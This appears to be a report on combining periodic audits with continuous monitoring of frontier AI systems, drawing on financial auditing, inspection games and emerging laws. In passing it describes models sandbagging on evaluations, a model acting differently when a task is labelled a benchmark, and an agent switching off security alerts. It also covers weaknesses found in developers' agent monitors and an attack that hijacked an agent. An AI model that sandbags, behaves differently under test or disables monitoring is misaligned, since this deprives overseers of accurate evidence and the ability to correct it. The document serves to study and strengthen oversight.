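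An auditor can still set a threshold for each claim, based on how close the system already is to the limit. Suppose a developer claims that a model can solve no more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A rise of three percentage points matters little if the model solved 20% at the audit, but would take it past the limit if it solved 48%. Financial auditors also treat some small amounts, such as a bribe, as material because of what they are. A single verified success at a task that the developer had called impossible for the model should also count as material.

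### Testing the developer's own monitor

The division of work between managers and auditors carries over well. An AI developer can monitor far more of its system than an outsider can, so an auditor has good reason to use the developer's results. The auditor should do so only after testing how the developer gets them. The auditor should also ask whether a model can interfere with the monitor, since one of OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts.

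Planting changes to see whether the monitor detects them would be a stronger test than reading its records. Kogan and colleagues planted errors in hospital data for this purpose. An AI developer could replace the model on a test endpoint with a slightly retrained or quantized copy without telling its monitoring team. If the monitor detected all 30 independent planted changes, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of changes of that kind, though it could still miss subtler ones.

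Outside monitors also give the auditor a check that finance lacks, because anyone with an account can send probes to a public endpoint, while nobody outside a company can post test entries to its ledger. If several outside monitors raise alarms on the same day and the developer reported nothing, the auditor knows to ask about that day first.

### The missing record of what a model could have done

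Mökander thinks AI auditors can learn much from financial audits but warns that the analogy "only goes so far", because people can carry assumptions from one field to another without examining them. One such assumption is that someone outside the company can confirm its records.

In accounting, records constrain one another. A $10,000 sale on credit raises both the company's revenue and the amount its customers owe. Someone who invents such a sale must also invent the debt, or the books won't balance. The auditor can ask the customer whether it owes the money, and later look for the payment on a bank statement, so whoever invented the sale may also have to persuade the customer to lie.

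An identity claim can have outside confirmation of this kind. Gao and colleagues, for example, compared commercial endpoints with Meta's published weights. Another tester can check a floor claim by repeating the task. But nobody keeps a record of the hacking tasks that a model would have solved with a better prompt or better tools. A model's scores on different tests don't have to balance either. METR's cross-check of GPT-5.6 Sol against other benchmarks was sensible, but a mismatch would only have given METR a reason to investigate.

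Defenders of the analogy could reply that accounts also contain claims that nobody can confirm when the company makes them. At the end of the year, for example, a bank has to estimate how many customers will fail to repay their loans. The auditor examines the method and assumptions behind the estimate, and a year later compares it with what customers paid. A ceiling claim is more like this estimate than like a cash balance, and an auditor can similarly examine how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability. But the bank eventually learns the true figure, while there is no set date when testers will know whether a ceiling claim was true. A year without a success may only mean that nobody found the right method.

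The number of possible inputs is a related difficulty. A company that made 10 million payments last year can test every one for duplicates, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Even though nearly all of these are gibberish, there are still far too many meaningful ones to try.

The IIA's first guide to continuous auditing, in 2005, described a move from testing samples to testing "100 percent of transactions". A practitioner in GRC Report's *The Idea of Continuous Assurance* objects that even this is still auditing the past. The objection is even stronger for AI, because a provider could check every answer its model gave last year and still learn nothing about tasks that no user had tried.

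A ledger entry also stays as posted unless someone tampers with it, so an auditor can return later with a better test. The people who make the entries do adapt to auditors, as WorldCom's managers did when they kept a ratio steady with false entries. But a model can change its behaviour during the test itself, as Fable 5.2 did when the prompt described a task as part of a benchmark.

Stored transcripts of ordinary use have some of the same advantage as a financial ledger. The model produced them before the auditor chose what to look for, and it can't revise them if the company protects its logs. They are therefore good evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, but poor evidence of abilities it never used. The evidence about misbehaviour is weaker if the model expects someone to read everything it writes.

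### Proposals modelled on finance

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki made the first detailed attempt to connect the two fields in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They define continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They looked for existing AI auditing tools and frameworks that could do this, and gave each publication one point for each of six features it had, such as automation, repetition, real-time operation and predetermined criteria. The largest group, 18 publications, scored two points or fewer.

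The scores measure whether a proposal has the features of continuous auditing, but not whether it detects important changes. The survey also predates the monitors that compare log probabilities or sampled text, which would probably score well for automation and repetition.

Minkkinen and colleagues also examined continuous auditing systems from finance and concluded that they would not transfer directly to AI, because they are organised around items such as invoices and purchase orders. An auditor of AI systems would first have to decide what to examine, which norms to turn into tests, and which parts of the work to leave to people.

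Minkkinen and colleagues also raise the problem of an infinite regress, in which each automated auditor needs another to audit it. They reasonably recommend keeping the auditing system simple and transparent. The problem is manageable for a simple monitor such as a CUSUM program, because an auditor can feed it invented data with a known change and check when the alarm sounds. If one language model grades another, the grader can also drift, as in Li's experiments, so the auditor has a second model to check. Financial auditors may soon face the same difficulty, since the IIA's 2025 guide recommends using AI to analyse transactions and controls.

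*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) draws on two real projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits. In the other, small companies stored health data on a shared platform for research. The team asked what auditors would want to know and designed an infrastructure to collect the evidence automatically.

The example questions include whether a run finished successfully, whether the platform checked patients' consent, and which software libraries a study used. An auditor can answer all of these from a complete log, much as they can check a ledger to see whether someone approved a payment. Another question, how the system's average confidence in its answers changes over time, is closer to an anomaly test. A model can be confidently wrong, so a steady average wouldn't prove that the answers are right. The permit system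 also records users' corrections, which are better evidence because a person can read the permit and see what the answer should have been.

None of these questions is about the most a system could do, so the design suits checks of whether a system followed a procedure, and some checks of floor claims. Waltersdorfer and colleagues had built only part of the design as a prototype and had not yet fully evaluated it, so there is no evidence yet of how many problems it would find.

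In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the companies that build the most advanced models. They divide internal audits into three levels and estimate how quickly the findings at each level go out of date.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, safety classifiers | Fast |
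| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | At a medium rate |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowly |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that continuous auditing is best suited to system-level controls and "certain model-adjacent technical signals". Access rights and logging settings fit this description because they have values that a program can check. The paper cites the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. A regular scan for missing patches, one of the IIA's standard examples, looks for this kind of gap between policy and practice.

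The financial approach is limited for AI because findings about models go out of date fastest but are the hardest to automate. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing the most dynamic of these risks every three or six months, though they acknowledge that this is costly and disruptive. They note that system-level checks can establish whether a company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed, so these checks can't replace the audits. Their recommendations are plausible, but they based them on auditing standards and argument and did not test them in a company.

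### Could monitoring lengthen the time between audits?

In its 2015 guide, the IIA suggested that ongoing assessments could "lengthen the time between traditional audit engagements". The idea is sensible if the automated tests cover the main ways the auditor's conclusion could become false.

A simple calculation shows why the same argument works for some AI claims and not for others. Suppose events that make a claim false occur at an average rate of λ a year, and the auditor accepts a probability *r* that one will have occurred unnoticed before the next audit. If the rate is constant, the longest acceptable interval is

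*T* = −ln(1 − *r*)/λ years.

A monitor allows a longer interval between audits because the events it detects no longer count towards λ. The following rates are invented. We assume that the auditor accepts a 10% risk, that the monitor detects 90% of relevant changes to the system and nothing else, and that somebody promptly re-examines the claim after each alarm.

| Claim | Relevant changes to the system, per year | Other causes, per year | Interval without a monitor | Interval with a monitor |
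|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| Floor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 months | 9 months |
| Ceiling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 months | 3 months |

Only a change to the system can make an identity claim false, so a sensitive monitor that keeps the audit's baseline, or nightly checks of the version and settings, could justify a much longer interval between audits. A floor claim could also go longer between audits if the operator regularly reruns the same tasks under the conditions the claim specifies. But it can still become false for other reasons, for example if users start bringing harder work than those tasks represent.

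Monitoring adds almost nothing to a ceiling claim, because better prompts, tools and harnesses can make the claim false without any change to the model. Risks can also grow because people learn to use a model differently. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which humans still closely directed its model's work. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Comparing an endpoint's answers with a baseline could not have revealed this change in how attackers worked.

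The IIA left the suggestion of longer intervals between audits out of its 2025 guide, which ties audit frequency to risk and the "velocity of change", among other factors. The guide doesn't explain the omission, so the omission is only weak evidence that the IIA changed its mind. For advanced AI, the speed of change is a reason for shorter intervals. Gomez and colleagues treat continuous auditing as a complement to periodic audits, and cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, about three would appear between annual audits.

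Nobody has yet derived suitable audit intervals from data on how long audit findings about AI remain true. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates continuous monitoring from calendar-based review, scheduled challenges and reassessment after particular events. It calls its own schedules illustrative defaults that each organisation should justify for itself. Until better evidence exists, an auditor could postpone the next check of an identity claim or a narrowly defined floor claim if the monitor has raised no alarms. The absence of alarms is not a reason to delay the next audit of a ceiling claim, though an alarm can be a reason to hold that audit earlier.

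## How should monitoring and periodic audits be combined?

An auditor can test the upper limit of what a system can do, and a monitor can check every few hours whether the system is still the one that was audited. To combine the two, the auditor has to leave a baseline for the monitor to compare the system against, and somebody has to decide in advance what will happen after an alarm.

### The full cycle

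Suppose a developer claims that a model can solve no more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The auditor tries to disprove the claim using the best available harness, many attempts per task and, if the developer allows it, training on similar tasks to undo any sandbagging. The model solves 40%. The auditor then separately records, for the monitor, the version and settings of the system customers will use and its answers to several thousand probes, collected over at least a week.

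When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator can first triage it within a few hours by sending fresh probes to see whether the difference persists, checking the monitor for faults, comparing the settings with the audit's list and asking the developer what changed. If the difference is real and nothing harmless explains it, the operator reruns the hacking tasks exactly as the auditor ran them. If the score is near 40%, the audit's finding stands, and the operator can add the changed system's answers as another baseline while keeping the original. If the score is clearly higher, the auditor starts again with full elicitation.

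The auditor should also plant unannounced changes to measure what share of them the monitor catches and how long it takes somebody to act. If the monitor catches 40 of 50, the estimated share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. *R-BED* also calls for independent tests of monitors, but nobody has yet validated that framework in practice.

### How long would a change go unnoticed?

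If a relevant change is equally likely on any day between audits *T* days apart, and the next audit catches it, it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average. Now add a monitor that catches a share *d* of such changes after *L* days. The mean becomes roughly

*dL* + (1 − *d*)*T*/2.

With yearly audits, a monitor that catches 80% of changes and a detection delay of 21 days, the mean falls from about 183 days to 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 182.5 = 53 days. (The formula slightly overstates the wait, because an auditor may find a change that occurred just before the audit sooner than the monitor does.)

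| Arrangement | Mean days unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Yearly audit, no monitor | 183 |
| Audit every six months, no monitor | 91 |
| Yearly audit, monitor catches 80% after 21 days | 53 |
| Yearly audit, monitor catches 80% after 2 days | 38 |
| Audit every six months, monitor catches 80% after 21 days | 35 |
| Yearly audit, monitor catches 95% after 21 days | 29 |

In this example, catching more kinds of change helps more than catching the same ones faster. Most of the 53-day mean comes from the fifth of changes that the monitor misses, which a faster alarm would not affect. The share of changes the monitor catches is also harder to estimate than its speed. The 50 planted changes give an interval of 67% to 89% for that share, which corresponds to a mean between 39 and 74 days.

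*L* also includes the time people take to respond to an alarm. If nobody looks at one for two weeks, *L* rises from 21 days to 35, which adds 11 days to the mean.

The formula also assumes that the next audit finds every change the monitor missed. If each audit has only a 50% chance of finding such a change, the change goes undetected for an extra year on average, and the overall mean rises from 53 days to 126.

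For a claim that was false from the start, *d* is zero, because the system never departs from its baseline. The claim stays wrong for the full 365 days, and a second audit that uses the same method will miss the error again. A few such claims can account for most of the average time that false claims go unnoticed. Suppose that, of ten false claims, one was already false at the audit and goes unnoticed for three years, while the other nine go unnoticed for 53 days on average. The mean over all ten is 157 days, and the first claim accounts for about 70% of it. An auditor who has to choose between better elicitation and a faster monitor should therefore usually choose better elicitation, at least for claims about the most a system can do.

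### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues include monitoring in their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts they made in January 2026. Their forecasts for levels 3 and 4 also depended on significant investment beginning soon.

| Level | Monitoring | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Ready |
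|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | None; one audit lasting weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Some, including checks that the deployed model is the audited one | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
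| 3, high | Automated monitoring of behaviour, deployments and computing use over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Automated and manual monitoring of every risk-relevant system, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that the designers did not foresee; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

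Auditors also get more access at each level. At level 1, they send requests to several versions of a system, with the safety classifiers on or off, and take most of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, use some access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and record a statistical signature of the model to compare with the deployed model. At level 3, they can examine any system or decision. At level 4, several unconnected teams each check the same facts, and some of them also attack the verification tools.

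The scale is useful for describing an audit of a whole company, but a single claim may not need every part of a level. An outsider can already monitor an identity claim with B3IT for a few dollars a year, without waiting for a level 2 audit. A claim about the most a model can do may need more elicitation than level 1 provides.

A monitor that works is also likely to cost less than more frequent audits. To reach a mean of 53 days with audits alone, a developer would need one every 107 days, or about 3.4 a year. At level 1 prices, that would cost between $1 million and $2 million a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for one audit and a monitor. Staff to investigate the alarms would probably cost far more than the probes, but staff costs would have to be very high to close the gap.

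### Matching the audit to the rate of change

On a single schedule, auditors would check some parts of a company too often and others too rarely. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a full assessment once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, security and the rules for releasing a model. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review. Automated monitoring would cover the endpoint's behaviour, configuration and use, which can all change daily. A lead auditor would combine the results.

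This plan works well when a monitor can observe what is changing quickly. A monitor can't observe improvements in harnesses, so the events that prompt a review should include important new harnesses and elicitation methods, as well as the company's own releases.

Brundage and colleagues also want certificates that lapse when conditions change. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and would define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review is complete. They cite aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval.

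A certificate should not lapse at the first alarm, because even with a monitor that averages 500 days between false alarms, an unchanged system could lose its certificate within a year. Marking the certificate "under review" during triage would warn users without revoking it. The certificate still needs an expiry date, because if it lapsed only after a detected change, it could last forever when the monitor can't detect the relevant changes.

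A change to the system also need not invalidate every finding. *R-BED* attaches to each piece of evidence the configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Suppose an auditor has evidence for two claims about a customer service agent that can issue refunds. The first is that a check on the company's server rejects any refund over the limit, whatever the model writes. The second is that the model correctly decides which customers deserve a refund. If the company replaces the model, only the second claim needs retesting, because the server check doesn't depend on the model. If the company rewrites the server's code, the first claim needs retesting. This saves work, but only if the list of dependencies is complete. An auditor who forgot that the model could call a second payment tool would keep relying on evidence that no longer applied.

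### A European specification for continuous audits

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a similar cycle as a formal procedure. ETSI is one of three organisations the European Union recognises to set European standards. The specification offers a way to meet legal duties to monitor AI systems, but the law doesn't require anyone to use it.

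The company first lists the requirements that apply to its system, from laws, standards, internal policies and customers. It then turns each requirement into something a program can measure, with a method and a threshold. The specification calls this step operationalization. For example, a rule that a support assistant must protect personal data might become a daily test in which no more than one reply in 10,000 may contain another customer's address.

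Before the automated loop can start, the people who will rely on the results must review and approve the document that describes the metrics. They do this once, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. After approval, software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds, reports whether the system still conforms, and checks in later rounds whether any corrections worked. A round can be started by a scheduled date, a planned update or an unexpected event such as a drop in performance.

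The company can use the evidence from monitoring to assess itself, give an outside auditor access to it, or give it to a certification body, which uses it to maintain what ETSI calls a "living certificate". In the last case, software could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The company is then liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for making the decision correctly.

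Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that the initial approval is effectively an audit, because the monitoring loop is only software applying metrics that somebody chose, and a qualified person has to judge on a particular day whether those metrics support the claim. Brown's company sells audits of this kind, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the specification supports him. He quotes its requirement that an outside auditor "shall verify or formally accept the scope and operationalization" that the company has defined.

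That approval matters a lot, because the company under audit leads the choice of metrics. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a presentation by Knoblauch, who worked on the method, acknowledges that this step can be subjective and that some aspects of quality can't be measured. For a claim about a model's hacking ability, for example, if the approved metric is the model's score with a weak harness, the loop can report every hour for a year that the model stays under the limit, and every report will repeat the same mistake. The specification's two worked examples, leaks of personal data from a support assistant and data drift in demand forecasting, concern ordinary behaviour, which suits automatic thresholds much better than hacking ability does.

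So far there is little evidence of how well the method works. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images. A trial on one system can show that the method is workable, but not how many problems it would miss across many systems.

### How large a change should trigger a new audit?

ETSI's "significant change" and Brundage and colleagues' "material change" both need a numerical threshold, but nobody has agreed on one. Auditing after every alarm would be too expensive. Chauvin and colleagues' first study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a level 1 audit after each would cost roughly $260,000 to $520,000 per endpoint per year. Many of those audits would probably find only a hardware or software change.

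Any confirmed change of weights should reopen an identity claim. For a claim about a score, the trigger for reopening it should lie between the audited result and the limit. In the hacking example, an auditor might choose 45%.

A retest needs more attempts to detect a smaller rise. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of noticing a real rise. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% then takes about 210 independent attempts, while detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 830. At $2 to $3 per attempt, these retests cost around $500 and $2,000. Both cost far less than an audit, so it makes sense for a small rise to trigger a retest and a larger one to trigger a new audit.

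As with slow drift, the operator should measure change from the audited score, not from the previous version's score. Otherwise, five updates that each add two points could take the model from 40% to the limit without setting off a five-point trigger.

The developer and auditor should agree on the triggers for a new audit before monitoring begins. Once a score has risen, a developer with a release planned for next week has a strong reason to say the rise doesn't matter. A threshold agreed in advance can still be wrong, but the developer can't choose it after seeing the result. The auditor should also be able to call for a new audit when no score has crossed its threshold, for example after a serious incident or a report from an employee.

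### Unannounced checks

A company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Suppose an auditor makes four one-day checks a year, each in a different month, and the company switches off an expensive safeguard in some of the other months. If the company knows the four months, the auditor never catches it. If the auditor picks the months at random and keeps them secret, the auditor has a one in three chance of catching a safeguard that is off for one whole month, a 75% chance if it is off for three months, and a 97% chance if it is off for six. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of misreporting, where secret dates removed the protection that a published schedule had given to misreporting.

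Game theorists have studied this problem for decades as "inspection games". *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a classic case in which an inspector has a few visits to spread over a longer period, and the company knows how many remain. If the inspector can commit in advance to a suitable random plan, the company obeys the rules as long as visits remain. An auditor with four visits a year who has used them all by September therefore deters nothing until January. Automated probes are cheap enough to continue all year. *Audit Games* (2013) also finds that an auditor does better by committing to a strategy first than by choosing at the same time as the other side.

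A simple version of the game shows why larger fines may not reduce violations. Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a rule and pays a fine *F* if an inspector comes. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when the chance of inspection exceeds *g*/*F*. With a gain of $1 million and a fine of $10 million, that chance is 10%. Doubling the fine halves it to 5%, but an inspector who isn't committed to a plan may then inspect half as often. If an inspection costs *c* and catching a violation is worth *B* to the inspector, inspections are worthwhile only when the chance of a violation exceeds *c*/*B*, so violations settle at about that rate whatever the fine. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also notes that people in laboratory experiments respond to penalties more than the theory predicts, so fines probably do some good. The theory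 is still a reason to make checks cheaper, since a lower *c* reduces violations.

Secret audit dates can delay the discovery of changes that were not timed to avoid an audit. With evenly spaced yearly audits, a change made at a random time goes unnoticed for 183 days on average. If the auditor instead picks a random day in each calendar year, some gaps between audits stretch to almost two years, and the average delay rises to 213 days. A sensible compromise is to keep the full audit on a regular schedule and add short checks at random times.

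Full audits are difficult to keep secret because the auditor needs the developer to arrange access, computing power and interviews. Small checks are easier to keep secret because an operator can rerun part of the audit through an ordinary customer account, at a time the developer doesn't know. According to *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), data-protection authorities in the EU already make unannounced inspections, and Brundage and colleagues include them at level 4. But a test through a customer account reveals its questions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep audit questions or train on them, and a developer can't apply that promise to requests it doesn't know are part of an audit. The operator should therefore use each secret question once and save the most valuable ones for the full audit.

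### When the audit and the monitor share a blind spot

Using both a monitor and an audit is much better than using one only if they miss different changes. Suppose each misses 20% of important changes. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If both rely on the same tasks, prompts and scoring program, they may miss the same changes, and as many as 20% could get past both.

Repeating an audit helps only if later audits can catch faults that earlier ones missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. The second figure assumes that the auditor picks a new sample at random each year and misses faults only by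 chance. If the auditor instead inspects the same eight controls every year with a test that always overlooks the same faults, the chance stays at 32% however many audits are done.

Checks on AI systems often miss problems for systematic reasons rather than by chance, so similar checks tend to miss the same problems. A model that sandbags at the audit will probably sandbag again when given the same tasks. If the monitor and the audit use the same language model to grade answers, they will overlook the same errors.

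Auditors can plant changes in a system to measure how often the monitor and the periodic retest miss the same ones. Suppose an auditor plants 100 changes, and each method misses 20. If the misses were unrelated, about 4 changes would get past both. If 12 do, the methods share a weakness, and those 12 cases can help locate it. The people who plant the changes shouldn't be the ones who designed the monitor, because designers tend to think of changes that their own method can detect. They should also plant a few models that underperform on purpose from the start, as Taylor and colleagues did. The audit should detect these, but the monitor can't because there is no change in behaviour to detect.

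To reduce the overlap, the auditor can keep some tasks out of the monitor, change the elicitation method between audits, and periodically give the work to a different team. New methods make scores harder to compare over time, so the auditor should repeat the old test alongside the new one. If the old test still gives 40% and the new one gives 65%, the model probably hasn't changed, and the original claim was probably false from the start.

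## Who monitors AI systems between audits today, and how quickly have problems come to light?

Developers do most of the monitoring between audits, because only they have the weights, the logs of customers' requests and the unreleased models that their own staff use. They also mostly decide how often to check. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI wrote that it may repeat red-team assessments (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) periodically, or after changes to infrastructure or code.

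Outsiders have tested the internal monitoring of two developers. In early 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. That summer, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so a lack of alerts from an internal monitor is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it may seem.

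### What outsiders can see

Anyone with an account can send probes to a public endpoint, as Chauvin and colleagues did, although most endpoints don't return log probabilities. A few organisations get more access by agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR carried out a second round between August and October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The exercise is a recurring audit rather than a monitor, since it covers a whole company and runs on a timetable independent of model releases.

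METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR concluded that the section on automated AI research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought Anthropic's survey on the use of its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR published its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Both reviews appeared two to just over three months after the claims they examined, which is slow if an audit finding can become misleading within weeks.

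Government institutes also rely on agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. It found two vulnerabilities that it first thought nobody could exploit, which was in effect a claim about the limit of what an attacker could do. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

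Customers can see their own requests and the results, but not the provider's other traffic or its internal models. Customers that keep detailed logs can detect a change in a product, as AMD did with Claude Code. Some customers don't know which AI systems their own staff use, because employees may use personal accounts.

### NIST's report on monitoring

That last problem comes from a survey of practitioners by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views collected at three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting, which makes 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions. Two reviewers sorted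 the comments by theme and did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

The report divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the operator wants to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and can people understand the system? |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse the system? |
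| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people widely? |

Repeated tests of a floor claim belong under functionality, and sandbagging belongs under security. A company that assigns the two categories to separate teams could easily leave nobody responsible for a ceiling claim.

The participants' most basic complaint was a lack of trusted standards. They were often unsure what to measure, how to set a baseline, and how large a deviation should prompt action. They often had no correct answers to compare a live system's outputs with. Some also didn't know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour among the underexplored areas.

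Information about problems is also poorly shared. Participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that existing efforts to track them depend heavily on news coverage. One participant compared AI unfavourably with finance, where refined threat models help people find indicators of harm.

One attendee asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" Rao and colleagues listed this as an open question, along with how often to monitor and who should do it. Another attendee said that outside evaluations are often one-off.

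The report is a good record of what practitioners found difficult, but the number of comments on a problem doesn't show how common or serious it is. The organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and the literature search ended in June 2025, a year before the incidents that made monitoring a political issue.

### What laws and accords ask for

Few of the current rules require both an outside audit and monitoring, and fewer still deal directly with whether a capability claim is true.

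| Rule | Date and status | Audit by outsiders | Monitoring between audits | Capability claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties from December 2027 | For some systems, before sale | Yes, by the provider | Declared accuracy |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published in 2025, voluntary | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, where they bear on the gravest risks |
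| Illinois SB 315 | In force January 2027, audits from 2028 | Every year | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries | Developers disclose them, but auditors check compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | No | Incident reports | Through the developer's own disclosures |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Bill of 2025 | Voluntary certification | Left largely to the certifying body | Depends on that body's standards |
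| California AB 1405, as introduced | Bill of 2025 | Registers auditors without requiring audits | No | No |
| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of continuous monitoring. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the monitoring data can show whether accuracy has fallen below that level. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, though for many systems the provider carries this out itself. ETSI's specification for continuous audits offers one way to organise this work.

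Ceiling claims matter more for the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU covers separately. Its code of practice asks developers who sign it to monitor these models after release and to give independent evaluators free access for that purpose. It also asks them to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must also publish information about the capabilities and catastrophic risks of each new or substantially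 modified model when they deploy it (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

The auditor's task is narrower than those disclosures. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says the auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. A developer whose framework prescribes weak tests could therefore pass the audit and still be wrong about what its model can do, unless the auditor treated the weak tests as a material gap. Between audits, a state agency will receive incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

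Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's existing law on advanced models, SB 53, requires audits. New York does require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Because the 72 hours start only then, a developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

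Two other California bills dealt with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the broadest scope, but nobody can enforce it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). Evaluators told NPR that they work without uniform rules and that the companies hold most of the power.

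### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken quite different approaches.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

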